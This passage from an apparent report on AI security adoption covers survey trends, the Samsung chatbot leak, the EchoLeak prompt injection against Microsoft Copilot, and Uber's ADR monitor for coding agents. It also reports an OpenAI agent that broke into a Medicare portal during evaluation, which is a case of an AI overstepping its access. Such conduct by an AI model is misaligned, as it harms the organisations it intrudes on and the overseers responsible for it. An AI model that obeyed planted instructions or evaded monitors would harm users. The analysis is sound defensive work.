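| 2024 | A process for assessing AI tools before use (World Economic Forum) | 321 qualified respondents | – | 37% |
| 2024 | Security practices specifically for AI (UK government) | AI users among 350 businesses | – | 40% at most |
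| 2025 | A process for assessing AI tools before use (World Economic Forum) | 804 qualified respondents | – | 64% |
| 2025 | Security measures for the risks of AI (UK government) | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI | – | 24% |
| 2025–26 | Cybersecurity as a risk of AI (McKinsey and Stanford HAI) | People responsible for AI at about 500 organisations | 72% | 61% |

The figures in the last column go up and down mainly because the questions and the respondents keep changing. Only a few pairs of rows are similar enough to compare, and even those comparisons need care.

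### The fall in concern in 2021

Between 2020 and 2021, the share of respondents who recognised cybersecurity as an AI risk fell by 6 percentage points in developed economies and by 12 in emerging ones. Cybersecurity was still the risk they recognised most often. McKinsey found the decline surprising because the threat of cyberattacks had grown during the pandemic. Respondents in emerging economies also reported less work on several of the main risks.

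Part of the fall may come from newcomers. McKinsey put the question only to people whose organisations used AI, and in emerging economies that group grew from 45% of respondents to 57% in a single year. If we multiply the share using AI by the share of those who recognised the risk, we get

$$\text{2020:}\quad 0.45 \times 0.59 \approx 0.27 \qquad\qquad \text{2021:}\quad 0.57 \times 0.47 \approx 0.27$$

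In both years, then, about 27 of every 100 respondents in emerging economies both worked for an organisation that used AI and called cybersecurity a relevant risk. The share who worked for such an organisation but didn't call cybersecurity a relevant risk had grown.

Newcomers could account for the entire drop only if almost none of them recognised the risk, which seems unlikely. If they had recognised it half as often as established users, the share would have fallen from 59% to about 53%, half the actual decline. McKinsey also surveyed different people each year, so differences in who answered may explain some of the rest.

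The smaller fall in developed economies could be chance. With 500 randomly chosen respondents each year, for example, a difference of up to about 6 points would not be unusual. McKinsey's sample was not random, and it weighted responses by GDP, which usually makes estimates less precise. In 2022 McKinsey reported that recognition of AI risks had changed little since 2019, so the dip doesn't seem to have lasted.

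Respondents to the 2021 survey most often explained that their companies weren't dealing with every relevant risk because they lacked the capacity and had to set priorities. Among companies that earned less from AI, the next most common reason was that they didn't know how exposed they were, which 29% gave, compared with 17% of the companies with the highest returns. The engineers Mink and colleagues interviewed gave similar reasons.

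Respondents in emerging economies were more likely than others to say they were waiting for clearer regulation. They were also more likely to say that a formal assessment had shown mitigation would cost more than an incident. Such an assessment roughly follows the reasoning in Raff and colleagues' cost formula, and doing nothing may have been sensible for these companies. But the question covered all AI risks, from unfair decisions to physical accidents, so the answers don't show how many companies had compared these costs for attacks on their models.

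### Protection before generative AI

*McKinsey: AI Adoption Stagnating, Leaders Pulling Ahead* (Curry, 2023), a short article on the trade news site RTInsights, gives 48% for 2019 and 51% for 2022. Curry's wording doesn't distinguish between considering a risk relevant and mitigating it, but McKinsey later described the 51% as the share managing cybersecurity risks, so the 48% is probably the same measure. The 3-point rise is too small to mean much, because the 2022 figure comes from 744 people and could be off by more than 3 points in either direction even if the sample had been random.

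Spending on AI grew while the share of organisations protecting it stayed about the same. According to McKinsey, 40% of respondents at organisations using AI said in 2018 that it took more than 5% of their digital budget, and by 2022 more than half said so.

Even roughly half seems too high an estimate of how many organisations protected their models. Around the start of this period, only three of the 25 organisations that gave Siva Kumar and colleagues a usable answer said they secured their ML systems. The difference is probably because "cybersecurity" covers more than protecting models. A bank that encrypts its training data and requires strong passwords on the server can truthfully tell McKinsey that it is working on the cybersecurity risks of AI, though it may never have considered whether a thief could get past its fraud model by spending £200 at noon.

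### A different question in 2023

In a 2023 McKinsey survey, 53% of respondents said cybersecurity was a relevant risk of generative AI, and 38% said their organisations were working to reduce it. The introduction to *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk*, an interview with two McKinsey staff, describes the 38% as down from 51% the year before.

Companies could have kept all their defences and still produced that result. A bank that had protected its fraud model for years, but whose staff had just started using chatbots, could have answered yes in 2022 and no in 2023. Generative AI had been in wide use for only a few months, and many organisations had presumably not yet decided which tools to allow, let alone how to secure them. The 38% is better treated as the starting point for security in a new technology.

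It also fits the dilution described earlier, in which adoption grows faster than protection. In 2023, however, the new exposure was often inside organisations that already used AI, since an organisation experienced with predictive models could still be new to chatbots.

### The rise since 2024

The two rounds of the responsible AI survey are the best evidence that both concern and protection grew. Stanford HAI reports that recognition of cybersecurity as a risk rose from 66% to 72%, and mitigation rose from 53% to 61%. The wording and the type of respondent were similar enough to compare the two rounds, although the later one added two risks to the list.

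With 500 random respondents in each round, chance alone could easily produce a change of nearly 6 points. The rise in recognition is only slightly larger than that, and the 8-point rise in mitigation is somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 38% from 2023. For the later survey, McKinsey recruited people who were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They know more about their organisation's controls than a typical manager, and they have some reason to say that the controls exist. The rise from 38% to 53% therefore reflects a change of respondents as well as the return to a question about all AI.

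McKinsey carried out the later round between December 2025 and January 2026 and calls it the 2026 survey, while Stanford labels the same results 2025. The 72% in both publications is a single result, though the different dates might lead a reader to take it as confirmation from a second year or a second group of respondents.

**The gap between recognition and mitigation** was 13 points in the first round and 11 in the second. An 11-point gap sounds small, but it is the smallest possible share of organisations that saw the risk and did nothing. Let $r$ be the share that recognised the risk and $m$ the share working to reduce it. Some organisations may reduce a risk that the respondent doesn't consider relevant, for instance because a regulator requires it. The share that recognised the risk without working on it then lies in the range

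$$r - m \;\leq\; \text{recognised but not mitigated} \;\leq\; 1 - m$$

With $r = 0.72$ and $m = 0.61$, that is between 11% and 39% of respondents. The true figure is probably near the lower end, since few people would work on a risk they consider irrelevant.

The gap is widest for autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems, which 44% of respondents considered relevant and 29% were working on. This risk, one of two new to the list, mainly concerns agents. McKinsey describes the gap as especially large for intellectual property and personal privacy, but in Stanford's edition those gaps are 11 and 10 points, about the same as for cybersecurity.

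Respondents also named security most often when asked what kept them from using agents at full scale. "Security and risk concerns" was chosen by 62%, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty. Both publications present it as the main or top barrier. But the answers add up to about 300%, so respondents named about three obstacles each on average, and the 62% who chose security and risk did not necessarily consider it the main one. The option is also broad enough to include an agent that makes expensive mistakes without any attacker.

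More organisations in the survey said they were mitigating AI risks, but this may not mean they handled incidents better. About 8% reported an AI incident in each round, and the share of these that rated their own response as good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. However, 8% of 500 is only about 40 organisations, and the incidents included harms that no attacker had caused.

McKinsey replaced the single cybersecurity item with two in its main survey of August 2026, so the results can't extend the series. One item is AI-driven exploitation of technical vulnerabilities, and the other is AI-driven social engineering, which means tricking people, for example with a cloned voice. Both describe what attackers do with AI, so in the terms of NIST's profile, the question has moved from "Secure" towards "Thwart". A company that filters fake voice calls could answer yes even if it hasn't protected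 any models.

Tinkoff and colleagues report that the companies earning the most from AI (92 respondents) were much more likely than the others (1,429) to address AI-driven exploitation and unauthorised or unintended actions. The high earners also use AI in more parts of the business and run more agents, so they have more to protect. Grosse and colleagues also linked progress with AI to a larger number of defences.

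### Checking AI tools before using them

In autumn 2024 the World Economic Forum asked whether organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, and 37% said they did. Because the question names a particular practice, it is harder to answer loosely than one about "working to mitigate" a risk. In the same survey, 66% expected AI to have a major impact on cybersecurity in the following year (Arab News, *66% of organizations expect AI to have major cybersecurity impact in 2025*, 2025). That impact could include AI's usefulness to defenders, so the figure doesn't measure concern about the security of respondents' own models.

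A year later the share with an assessment process had risen to 64%. This is the largest increase in any of the repeated surveys and far too large to be sampling error, but the World Economic Forum had changed its sample considerably. The earlier figure came from 321 qualified respondents. According to the Forum, the later one came from 804 respondents in 92 countries, including 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other top executives. The remaining 260 or so included academics, people from civil society and public-sector security leaders.

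We can test how much of the rise a change in the sample could explain. Suppose that 321 of the 804 resembled the earlier respondents and that their share was still 37%. The other 483 would then need a share of

$$\frac{0.64 \times 804 - 0.37 \times 321}{483} \approx 0.82$$

The additional respondents were probably not more than twice as likely as the original ones to have such a process. Some of the increase is therefore probably real, but how much is unknown.

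The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. A single check is of limited use for a rented model, because the supplier can replace the model after the customer approves it. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as an assessment, so a bank that sent its supplier a questionnaire and one that spent two weeks attacking the tool before letting staff use it could both report having a process.

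The Forum's respondents also changed their main concern about generative AI. In the earlier survey, 47% named attackers' growing capabilities as their leading concern and 22% named data leaks. In the later one, 34% named data leaks and 29% named attackers' capabilities. More of them were now thinking about data leaking from their own tools, which is a better sign for the security of models than a general increase in alarm about AI.

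The Forum writes that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. However, the accompanying chart shows whether respondents thought each risk had increased or decreased, so 87% is probably the share who thought this risk had grown, which is a weaker claim than saying it grew fastest.

### British businesses

The Forum's respondents are mostly senior people at organisations with a security chief. Surveys of ordinary businesses show much less protection. In the UK government survey published in 2024, 47% of businesses using AI had no security practices specifically for it and another 13% were unsure, so at most 40% reported having any.

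Even this figure may be too high for the whole economy. Stedman, of the research company that ran the survey, says it interviewed 350 businesses by telephone in seven sectors chosen partly because they were likely to use a lot of AI. But many of these businesses had bought their AI as ready-made software, so a supplier may have been protecting models for customers who reported no practices of their own.

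The government's larger annual survey took place between August and December 2025. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary on Northern Ireland's business advice site, reports that 31% of UK businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of these had security measures for the risks of AI. Businesses in this second group therefore made up about 7% of all UK businesses.

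The earlier figure of 40% and the later 24% cover different groups, so they don't show that protection fell. The later group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet. If 20 of every 31 businesses in that group already used AI, and only those had taken measures, the share among users would be 37%. The government has no earlier result of its own to compare because, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, the questions about AI were new.

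Ordinary attacks are still more familiar to these businesses. In the same survey, phishing affected 38% of all UK businesses, more than were considering AI. A small firm may be right to spend its limited security budget on email filters and staff training.

Large companies gave different answers in a 2026 KPMG survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive. KPMG sells advice on both AI and security, so it benefits when executives worry about them. Three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations were concerned about the security and privacy risks of AI tools, while 43% of businesses were building security controls into their agents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers only agents, which some organisations were not using. Just over half of the organisations were deploying agents and another 30% were testing them. If the 43% all came from these two groups, about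 half of the organisations deploying or testing agents were building in such controls.

### Who does the work, and who pays

Evidence on staff usually comes from questions about who is in charge of AI in general. In the survey Stanford HAI published, information security was the function most often responsible for AI governance, at 21% of organisations, the same as a year earlier. Risk and compliance teams gained the most, rising from 13% to 19%, and specialised AI governance roles rose from 14% to 17%. The share of organisations with no responsible function fell from 9% to 5%.

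This is a change from the workplaces that Mink and colleagues described, where people often couldn't say who should defend a model. But governing AI and securing it are different jobs. A compliance officer may make sure every model has an owner and a written purpose without knowing how to test a model against altered inputs.

Clear responsibility seems to go with better controls. McKinsey scores organisations from 1 to 4 on how developed their responsible AI practices are. Those that made AI governance specialists or internal audit and ethics teams responsible for this work averaged 2.6, while those with no clear owner averaged 1.8. Only about 25 of the 500 organisations had no clear owner, so the lower average is based on very few answers. The link may also not be causal, because an organisation that takes the subject seriously may both appoint somebody and improve its controls.

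Hiring figures are no more specific. In 2022 McKinsey asked organisations which of nine AI-related roles, from software engineers to data visualisation specialists, they had filled in the past year. None was a security role, so organisations had nowhere to record people hired to defend their models. The closest earlier evidence is that six of 28 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues they were ready to assign staff.

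To measure staffing for model security properly, a survey would have to ask how much time people spend on it. A bank could report that information security is in charge of AI even if only one member of its ten-person security team works on the fraud model for one day a week, the equivalent of a fifth of a full-time employee.

Security spending is just as difficult to separate from other spending on responsible AI. Among organisations with at least $30 billion in annual revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, including 22% that budgeted at least $50 million. Most organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. These budgets cover specialist staff, technical systems and legal services, and they pay for work on fairness, privacy and compliance as well as security.

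Spending a large amount on responsible AI doesn't necessarily mean that it is a high priority. A company with $30 billion in revenue that spends $25 million is using less than 0.1% of its revenue, while a company with $500 million in revenue that spends $1 million is using 0.2%. McKinsey reports that organisations spending at least $25 million have more developed practices and more often see a substantial effect of AI on profit, and it concludes that such investment helps create value. But the organisations that can spend that much are mostly very large, and they would probably have more specialists and bigger AI projects anyway.

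The share of respondents who named resource or budget constraints as a main obstacle to responsible AI rose from 45% to 48%, although the most common obstacle was a lack of knowledge and training, at 59%. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 12% of organisations based in North America and 13% of those in Latin America and the Caribbean said they had cut their general security budgets because of geopolitical volatility. Some security teams may therefore have taken on responsibility for AI while their budgets were shrinking.

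## How chatbots and agents brought in the security teams

In 2018, a bank's security team could leave a fraud model to the data scientists, because the model took in numbers, returned a score and rarely caused anything that looked like a break-in. Generative AI created problems that were familiar to security teams, even to people who had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Employees were sending confidential material to an outside company, programs with access to internal files were reading emails from strangers, and software was using company passwords.

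### What Samsung's engineers gave to ChatGPT

In early April 2023, Korean media reported that Samsung employees had put sensitive material into ChatGPT. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that one employee uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting so that the chatbot could write the minutes. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) counts three cases, all in Samsung's chip division. The leaks came from engineers trying to finish their work faster, not from an attack on a model.

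On 1 May Samsung banned such tools and warned staff that they could be fired for breaking its security rules. It later said the ban was temporary. The rules extended beyond the chip engineers to the division that makes phones and televisions. According to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, employees there could not use ChatGPT or the Google and Microsoft chatbots on any device at work, or type company information into one outside work. Many employees probably understood the reason, since 65% of respondents to an internal survey considered ChatGPT a security risk, according to SVC Online's *Samsung bans employees’ use of ChatGPT after source code is leaked*.

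The code had left Samsung's control, but Gordon reports no case of a competitor obtaining it. OpenAI could use what people typed to train later models, so a future ChatGPT might have repeated some of Samsung's code to a stranger. In late April 2023 OpenAI announced a setting that would let users keep their conversations out of training, and said it would exclude business subscribers' conversations automatically. These measures address the risk from training, but the text still goes to another company's computers.

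Security teams had dealt with similar leaks for years, such as an employee emailing a spreadsheet to a private account. Many companies run software that looks for confidential files being sent outside the company. Leaks through chatbots are harder to detect because people paste in fragments or describe a document in their own words. Blocking the website is simpler, but an employee can still retype a paragraph on a private phone at home, which Samsung could forbid but had no practical way to detect.

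Other large companies imposed limits around the same time. Amazon had warned its staff in January 2023 not to upload confidential information, and Fortune (2023) reported that JPMorgan and Bank of America had banned employees from using ChatGPT. Apple introduced restrictions in May.

Public bodies had the same problem with information that belonged to other people. In June 2023 the AI Incident Database recorded that reviewers of Australian government grant applications had reportedly put applicants' work into chatbots to produce their assessments. In another Australian case, *Incident 807* in the same database, a child protection worker in Victoria reportedly used ChatGPT to draft a court report. The report contained mistakes and understated the risks to the child, and the worker had allegedly shared sensitive details with OpenAI. A policy against leaks would have covered the sharing of those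 details but not the mistakes, which an approved chatbot could also have made.

Samsung also promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents. This is a sensible response to unapproved use, since employees with a decent approved tool have less reason to look for another. But an approved assistant is most useful if it can search the company's own files, and then employees don't have to paste anything in.

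### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant of this kind, answers employees' questions using the organisation's emails and documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. An outsider could obtain internal data through Copilot by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) treat the flaw as a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in something it reads.

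The table compares EchoLeak with the earlier example of the bank's assistant for dispute letters, assuming the assistant can also look up customers' files and send replies.

| Question | Copilot | The bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What did it read? | An outsider's email, alongside internal material | A fraudster's letter, alongside customers' files |
| What did it trust? | Instructions in the email, as if they came from the user | A planted sentence, as if it came from the bank |
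| What could leave? | Internal data that Copilot had gathered for its answer | Details from the files, in a reply to the fraudster |

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data this way, so removing any one prevents the theft. The bank could stop the assistant from reading letters, but that is the job it was given. It could deny the assistant access to customers' files, but the summaries would be less useful. Or it could let the assistant write only to the analyst's screen. This would interfere least with the assistant's work, but the bank would have to find every route by which text on the screen could get out, and the EchoLeak researchers found one that Microsoft had missed.

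The researchers got past each of Microsoft's protections, including a filter meant to recognise planted instructions. Reddy and Gujral still recommend several layers of defence, continuous testing, and giving an assistant access only to what it needs for the task.

Extra layers of defence help less when attackers can practise against each one. Spammers on Facebook usually didn't learn which defence had stopped them, but an attacker who can subscribe to the same assistant as the victim can test each layer in private until the whole sequence works. The same attack may then work against many customers until the supplier notices.

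Security teams could also list EchoLeak alongside flaws in products such as Windows, even without knowing how a language model works. In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues had found that flaws in models did not get the public reference numbers and severity scores that ordinary software flaws do. EchoLeak got the number CVE-2025-32711 and a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

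That manager could do little, though, because Microsoft ran the service and fixed it without any action by customers. Microsoft finished the repair in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers had unknowingly used a vulnerable product for about four months. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is normal and usually wise, but it meant that customers' main protection would have been to limit in advance what Copilot could read.

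Microsoft says that no attacker reached users' data through the flaw, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. EchoLeak was therefore a vulnerability and not an incident by Bieringer and colleagues' definition, which requires harm, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their title. Willison wrote that researchers had already found attacks of this type in a dozen products. In the earlier attacks he describes, the user still had to click a link.

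### Agents with passwords

A misled assistant can reveal information, but a misled agent can also use the account or password it has been given to pay a refund, delete a file or change a program. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which leads the country's cyber security, warned that poorly designed AI systems open new routes for attackers through excessive access, untrusted inputs and automatic actions without adequate safeguards.

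Connecting agents to other systems became much easier after late 2024, when the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets agents use tools such as a database or a company's ticketing system. A program that offers tools this way is called a server. By 2025 one public marketplace listed more than 16,800 servers, many written by people their users had never dealt with.

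Suppose the bank gives its refund agent permission to read dispute letters and pay up to £500. To the security team, the agent resembles a new clerk with a new account. But if a sentence planted in a letter causes the agent to pay a fraudster, no one has stolen a password or broken in, and an investigator will find that the bank's records show an authorised account making a payment within its limit.

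*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that the transport company Uber built for this problem. Ordinary monitoring software can record that a program read a file or contacted a website, but not what the user had asked for. If an employee asks an agent to summarise a ticket, and the agent reads secret keys and then contacts an unknown website, those actions are suspicious because the request did not call for them.

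ADR collects the missing information from the records that coding agents keep on employees' computers. Once an hour it gathers the user's requests, the agent's written reasoning, the tools it used and the results. One language model filters out the sessions that are clearly harmless. A second model investigates the rest and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy. Human analysts then review whatever it flags.

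When the paper appeared, Uber had been running the system for more than ten months, on over 7,200 computers and with more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. The system found hundreds of cases in which passwords, keys or other credentials had left the company's network. Li and colleagues describe these as inadvertent and write that attacks other than credential and data leaks were "exceedingly rare". The most common serious problem with agents at Uber was therefore close to Samsung's in 2023, except that a leaked credential may let a stranger into another system.

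Of the alerts that reached analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless, and 49% were false alarms. Most of the harmless ones came from Uber's own security staff testing its defences. Some of the false alarms came from employees using agents on large collections of code.

Because of the hourly schedule, a leaked password was already outside the company by the time ADR reported it, and the owners had to replace it. Uber then added a check that scans each request before it goes to the agent and blocks it if it seems to contain a credential. The check uses fixed patterns instead of a language model. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 (97.2%) were real credentials, but that percentage doesn't show how many credentials the check missed.

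### Zero false alarms in 260

Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, with 133 tool servers, about 25 of them malicious. These figures describe a test, not what Uber's employees encountered, so they don't show how common attacks are. ADR caught 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing tools each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms.

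Zero out of 260 is a good result, but at Uber's scale it leaves room for a lot of work. Let $p$ be the true rate of false alarms. The highest rate that would still produce none in 260 tasks with a probability of 5% is given by

$$(1-p)^{260} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.011$$

With 10,000 harmless sessions a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.1% would mean roughly 115 false alarms. The competing tool with the fewest false alarms, 30 out of 260, would produce more than 1,100. These figures are rough because real sessions differ from benchmark tasks, but they explain why Uber preferred to miss some attacks.

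According to the paper, running a language model on every event would be prohibitively expensive, but its results suggest that analysts' time may be the bigger constraint. ADR cost 2.4 cents per benchmark task, or about $240 for 10,000 tasks. Sending everything straight to the second model would raise the cost to $310 and the share of attacks caught from 67% to about 80%. But it also produced two false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks, which would be about 77 a day at Uber's scale, and someone would have to check each one. Real sessions may be longer and cost more than the benchmark tasks.

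ADR did worst on attacks that abused an agent's permissions, catching only one of five. Five is a very small sample, but the result is plausible because an agent misusing permissions it really holds looks much like one doing its job. Misuse of the bank's refund agent would be hard to spot for the same reason. A low payment limit would protect the bank even if the monitoring failed.

The evidence has a weakness, since most of the authors worked at Uber and the team tested its system, ADR, on its own benchmark. But ADR also did well on a public prompt injection benchmark, where it caught all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms in 55 harmless tasks.

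The wider research has a similar gap around permissions. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defensive work deals with injection. About half of the attacks were specific to agents. Roughly two in five also worked on plain language models, and these sometimes became worse once the model had tools. No type of defence did well on robustness, cost, coverage and scalability together, and stronger protection consistently made agents slower and more expensive to run.

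### The Medicare portal and similar cases

In 2026 agents also broke into organisations that had never installed them. On 19 June an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending during the company's internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent found a way into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

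Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of it by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
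| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has heard of it | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took nearly eight weeks to record the break-in, which it did during a review of billions of agent runs, and another four weeks to report it. It emailed the report to an address meant for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

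The government made the case public on 24 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Four days later OpenAI apologised (*How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). In October it admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). The government ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

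The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet examined the government's response in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found that officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none suited to this kind of incident. They were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its policy implications early on.

The case is hard to place in NIST's scheme of Secure, Thwart and Defend. "Thwart" comes closest, since Services Australia had to keep out an intruder that used AI, but no human attacker was behind it. No one had given the agent a password to the portal, either. Services Australia could have protected itself only by ordinary means, such as finding the flaw first or taking the portal offline. OpenAI could have restricted the agent's access to the internet. PM&C recommends that departments replace old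 technology and connect fewer systems to the internet, which would have been equally good advice before AI agents existed.

PM&C expects more incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported similar ones outside Australia. It adds that even the companies building the technology do not yet know the full extent of the risks.

### Did the incidents cause the concern?

The dates only partly support the view that the Samsung, EchoLeak and Medicare cases frightened organisations into taking AI security seriously.

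| Event | Became public | Could it explain a measured rise in concern? |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's leak | April 2023 | Hard to test, because McKinsey changed its question that year |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Possibly, since two surveys have rounds before and after it |
| The Medicare break-in | September 2026 | No, because the comparable rounds were already over |

Concern also began before these events. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, about six in ten of McKinsey's survey respondents at organisations using AI called cybersecurity a relevant risk. Amazon warned its staff about chatbots in January 2023, about three months before the news from Samsung.

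Australia's warnings also came before its scandal. On 11 June 2026, eight days before the break-in, the Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026) named AI among the technologies worsening the cyber threat. On 22 June, three days after the break-in but 11 weeks before the government learned of it, the cyber security agencies of Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners urged leaders to act on AI-enabled attacks, in ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). Both warnings focused more on attackers using AI than on the security of an organisation's own models. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government was already taking a harder line on AI before the case.

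EchoLeak is the only one of the three that falls between comparable survey rounds. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of respondents who recognised cybersecurity as an AI risk rose from 66% to 72% between 2024 and the winter of 2025–26. In the World Economic Forum's survey, data leaks overtook attackers' capabilities as the leading worry about generative AI. That change would fit respondents having EchoLeak in mind, but they may equally have been thinking of their own employees and chatbots. With only one round before June 2025 and one after it, nobody can tell whether concern was already rising.

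The rival explanation is that more organisations were using AI, so more had a reason to worry. We can get a rough idea of how much this contributes by multiplying the share of McKinsey's respondents whose organisation used AI (78% in late 2024 and 88% in 2025) by the share of users who recognised the risk:

$$\text{2024:}\quad 0.78 \times 0.66 \approx 0.51 \qquad\qquad \text{2025–26:}\quad 0.88 \times 0.72 \approx 0.63$$

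If recognition had stayed at 66%, wider use alone would have raised the result to 0.58, accounting for about 7 of the 12 points. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the two factors come from different surveys with different respondents.

The other 5 points come from the higher share of users who recognised the risk, which the arrival of new users doesn't explain. In emerging economies in 2021, AI use rose by 12 points while the share of users who recognised the risk fell by 12 points, which suggests that wider use isn't enough to raise concern among users.

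What organisations use AI for seems to matter more than how many of them use it. In 2021 an organisation new to AI might have had a sales forecast or a chatbot that answered simple questions. By 2025 a newcomer was more likely to have an assistant that read its email or an agent with an account. Companies were adopting agents for commercial reasons, and agents were getting attention without any scandal. Su and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud conference held 720 sessions on them in one week. The change in use fits the survey record better than incidents or wider use alone, but no survey has tested this explanation directly, for example by comparing organisations that have agents with similar ones that don't.

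The effects of incidents and wider use are also hard to separate, because the Samsung leak required its engineers to be using ChatGPT. Wider use may also raise concern through small incidents that never reach the news. Uber's security staff, for instance, had reason to worry without reading about leaks elsewhere, because they had found hundreds of their own company's passwords leaked.

There is better evidence that incidents influenced particular decisions than that they raised general concern. Samsung imposed its ban after finding the leaks, Uber added its check after analysts couldn't keep up with the alerts, and Australia ordered its review of old systems within a week of the Medicare disclosure. Grosse and colleagues likewise found, in their survey of 139 practitioners, that past incidents were linked to more defences but not to more worry.

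## How standards, laws and buyers made it a duty

Samsung, Uber and the Australian government each acted on AI security after something went wrong. An organisation that has had no such incident may act only in response to an outside demand, whether from a customer's questionnaire, an auditor's checklist or a law. Between 2020 and 2026, security groups and governments wrote much of the material for these demands, though most of it is still voluntary.

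Defending against an attack usually becomes a duty in four steps. Specialists describe the attack in a shared catalogue, a public body or industry group recommends measures against it, a law or contract requires some of those measures, and an auditor checks compliance. Poisoning is now catalogued, and guidance on it has been published. The main European law against it is due to apply from December 2027, and most of the audits have yet to take place.

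### MITRE's catalogue

In 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues called for a shared catalogue of attacks on ML models. That October, Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with 11 partners, including IBM, Nvidia, Airbus and Bosch. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks, so that its layout would be familiar to security analysts. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft and MITRE checked that the attacks worked against systems in real use. At a time when many companies had assigned nobody to secure ML, Siva Kumar and Ann Johnson, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote that it was "an infosec problem", which made it the security team's responsibility.

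MITRE has since renamed the matrix ATLAS. Each column covers one attacker goal, called a tactic, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and lists methods for reaching it, called techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the totals for September 2025 as 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 narrower sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies.

Much of ATLAS's later growth came from a project that MITRE began with companies in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, and say that updates now come out monthly. Five of the 16 companies they thank are banks.

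MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 edition, lists poisoning as AML.T0020. The entry consists of a name, a description, the kinds of system at risk (predictive, generative and agentic), the dates it was created and last changed, and a rating for how far the attack has got outside the laboratory. PromptRiskDB, a site that copies the catalogue, lists six mitigations for poisoning. One is an AI bill of materials, a list of the data, models and code that went into a system.

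MITRE last changed this entry on 31 July 2026. An older description, which still appears in MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, covers attackers who modify data or its labels. The gang in the earlier example did neither, because it made genuine night-time purchases that the bank recorded correctly. The new description also covers attackers who add data or manipulate how an organisation collects it, so a bank that works from the current entry is more likely to consider an attack like the gang's.

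The ratings differ widely among the attacks on models.

| Attack | Rating in July 2026 | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | Realized | Attackers have used it in a real incident |
| Model stealing | Realized | As above |
| Poisoning of the model itself | Demonstrated | Testers have shown it on a realistic system |
| Membership inference | Feasible | It has worked in research |
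| Model inversion | Feasible | As above |

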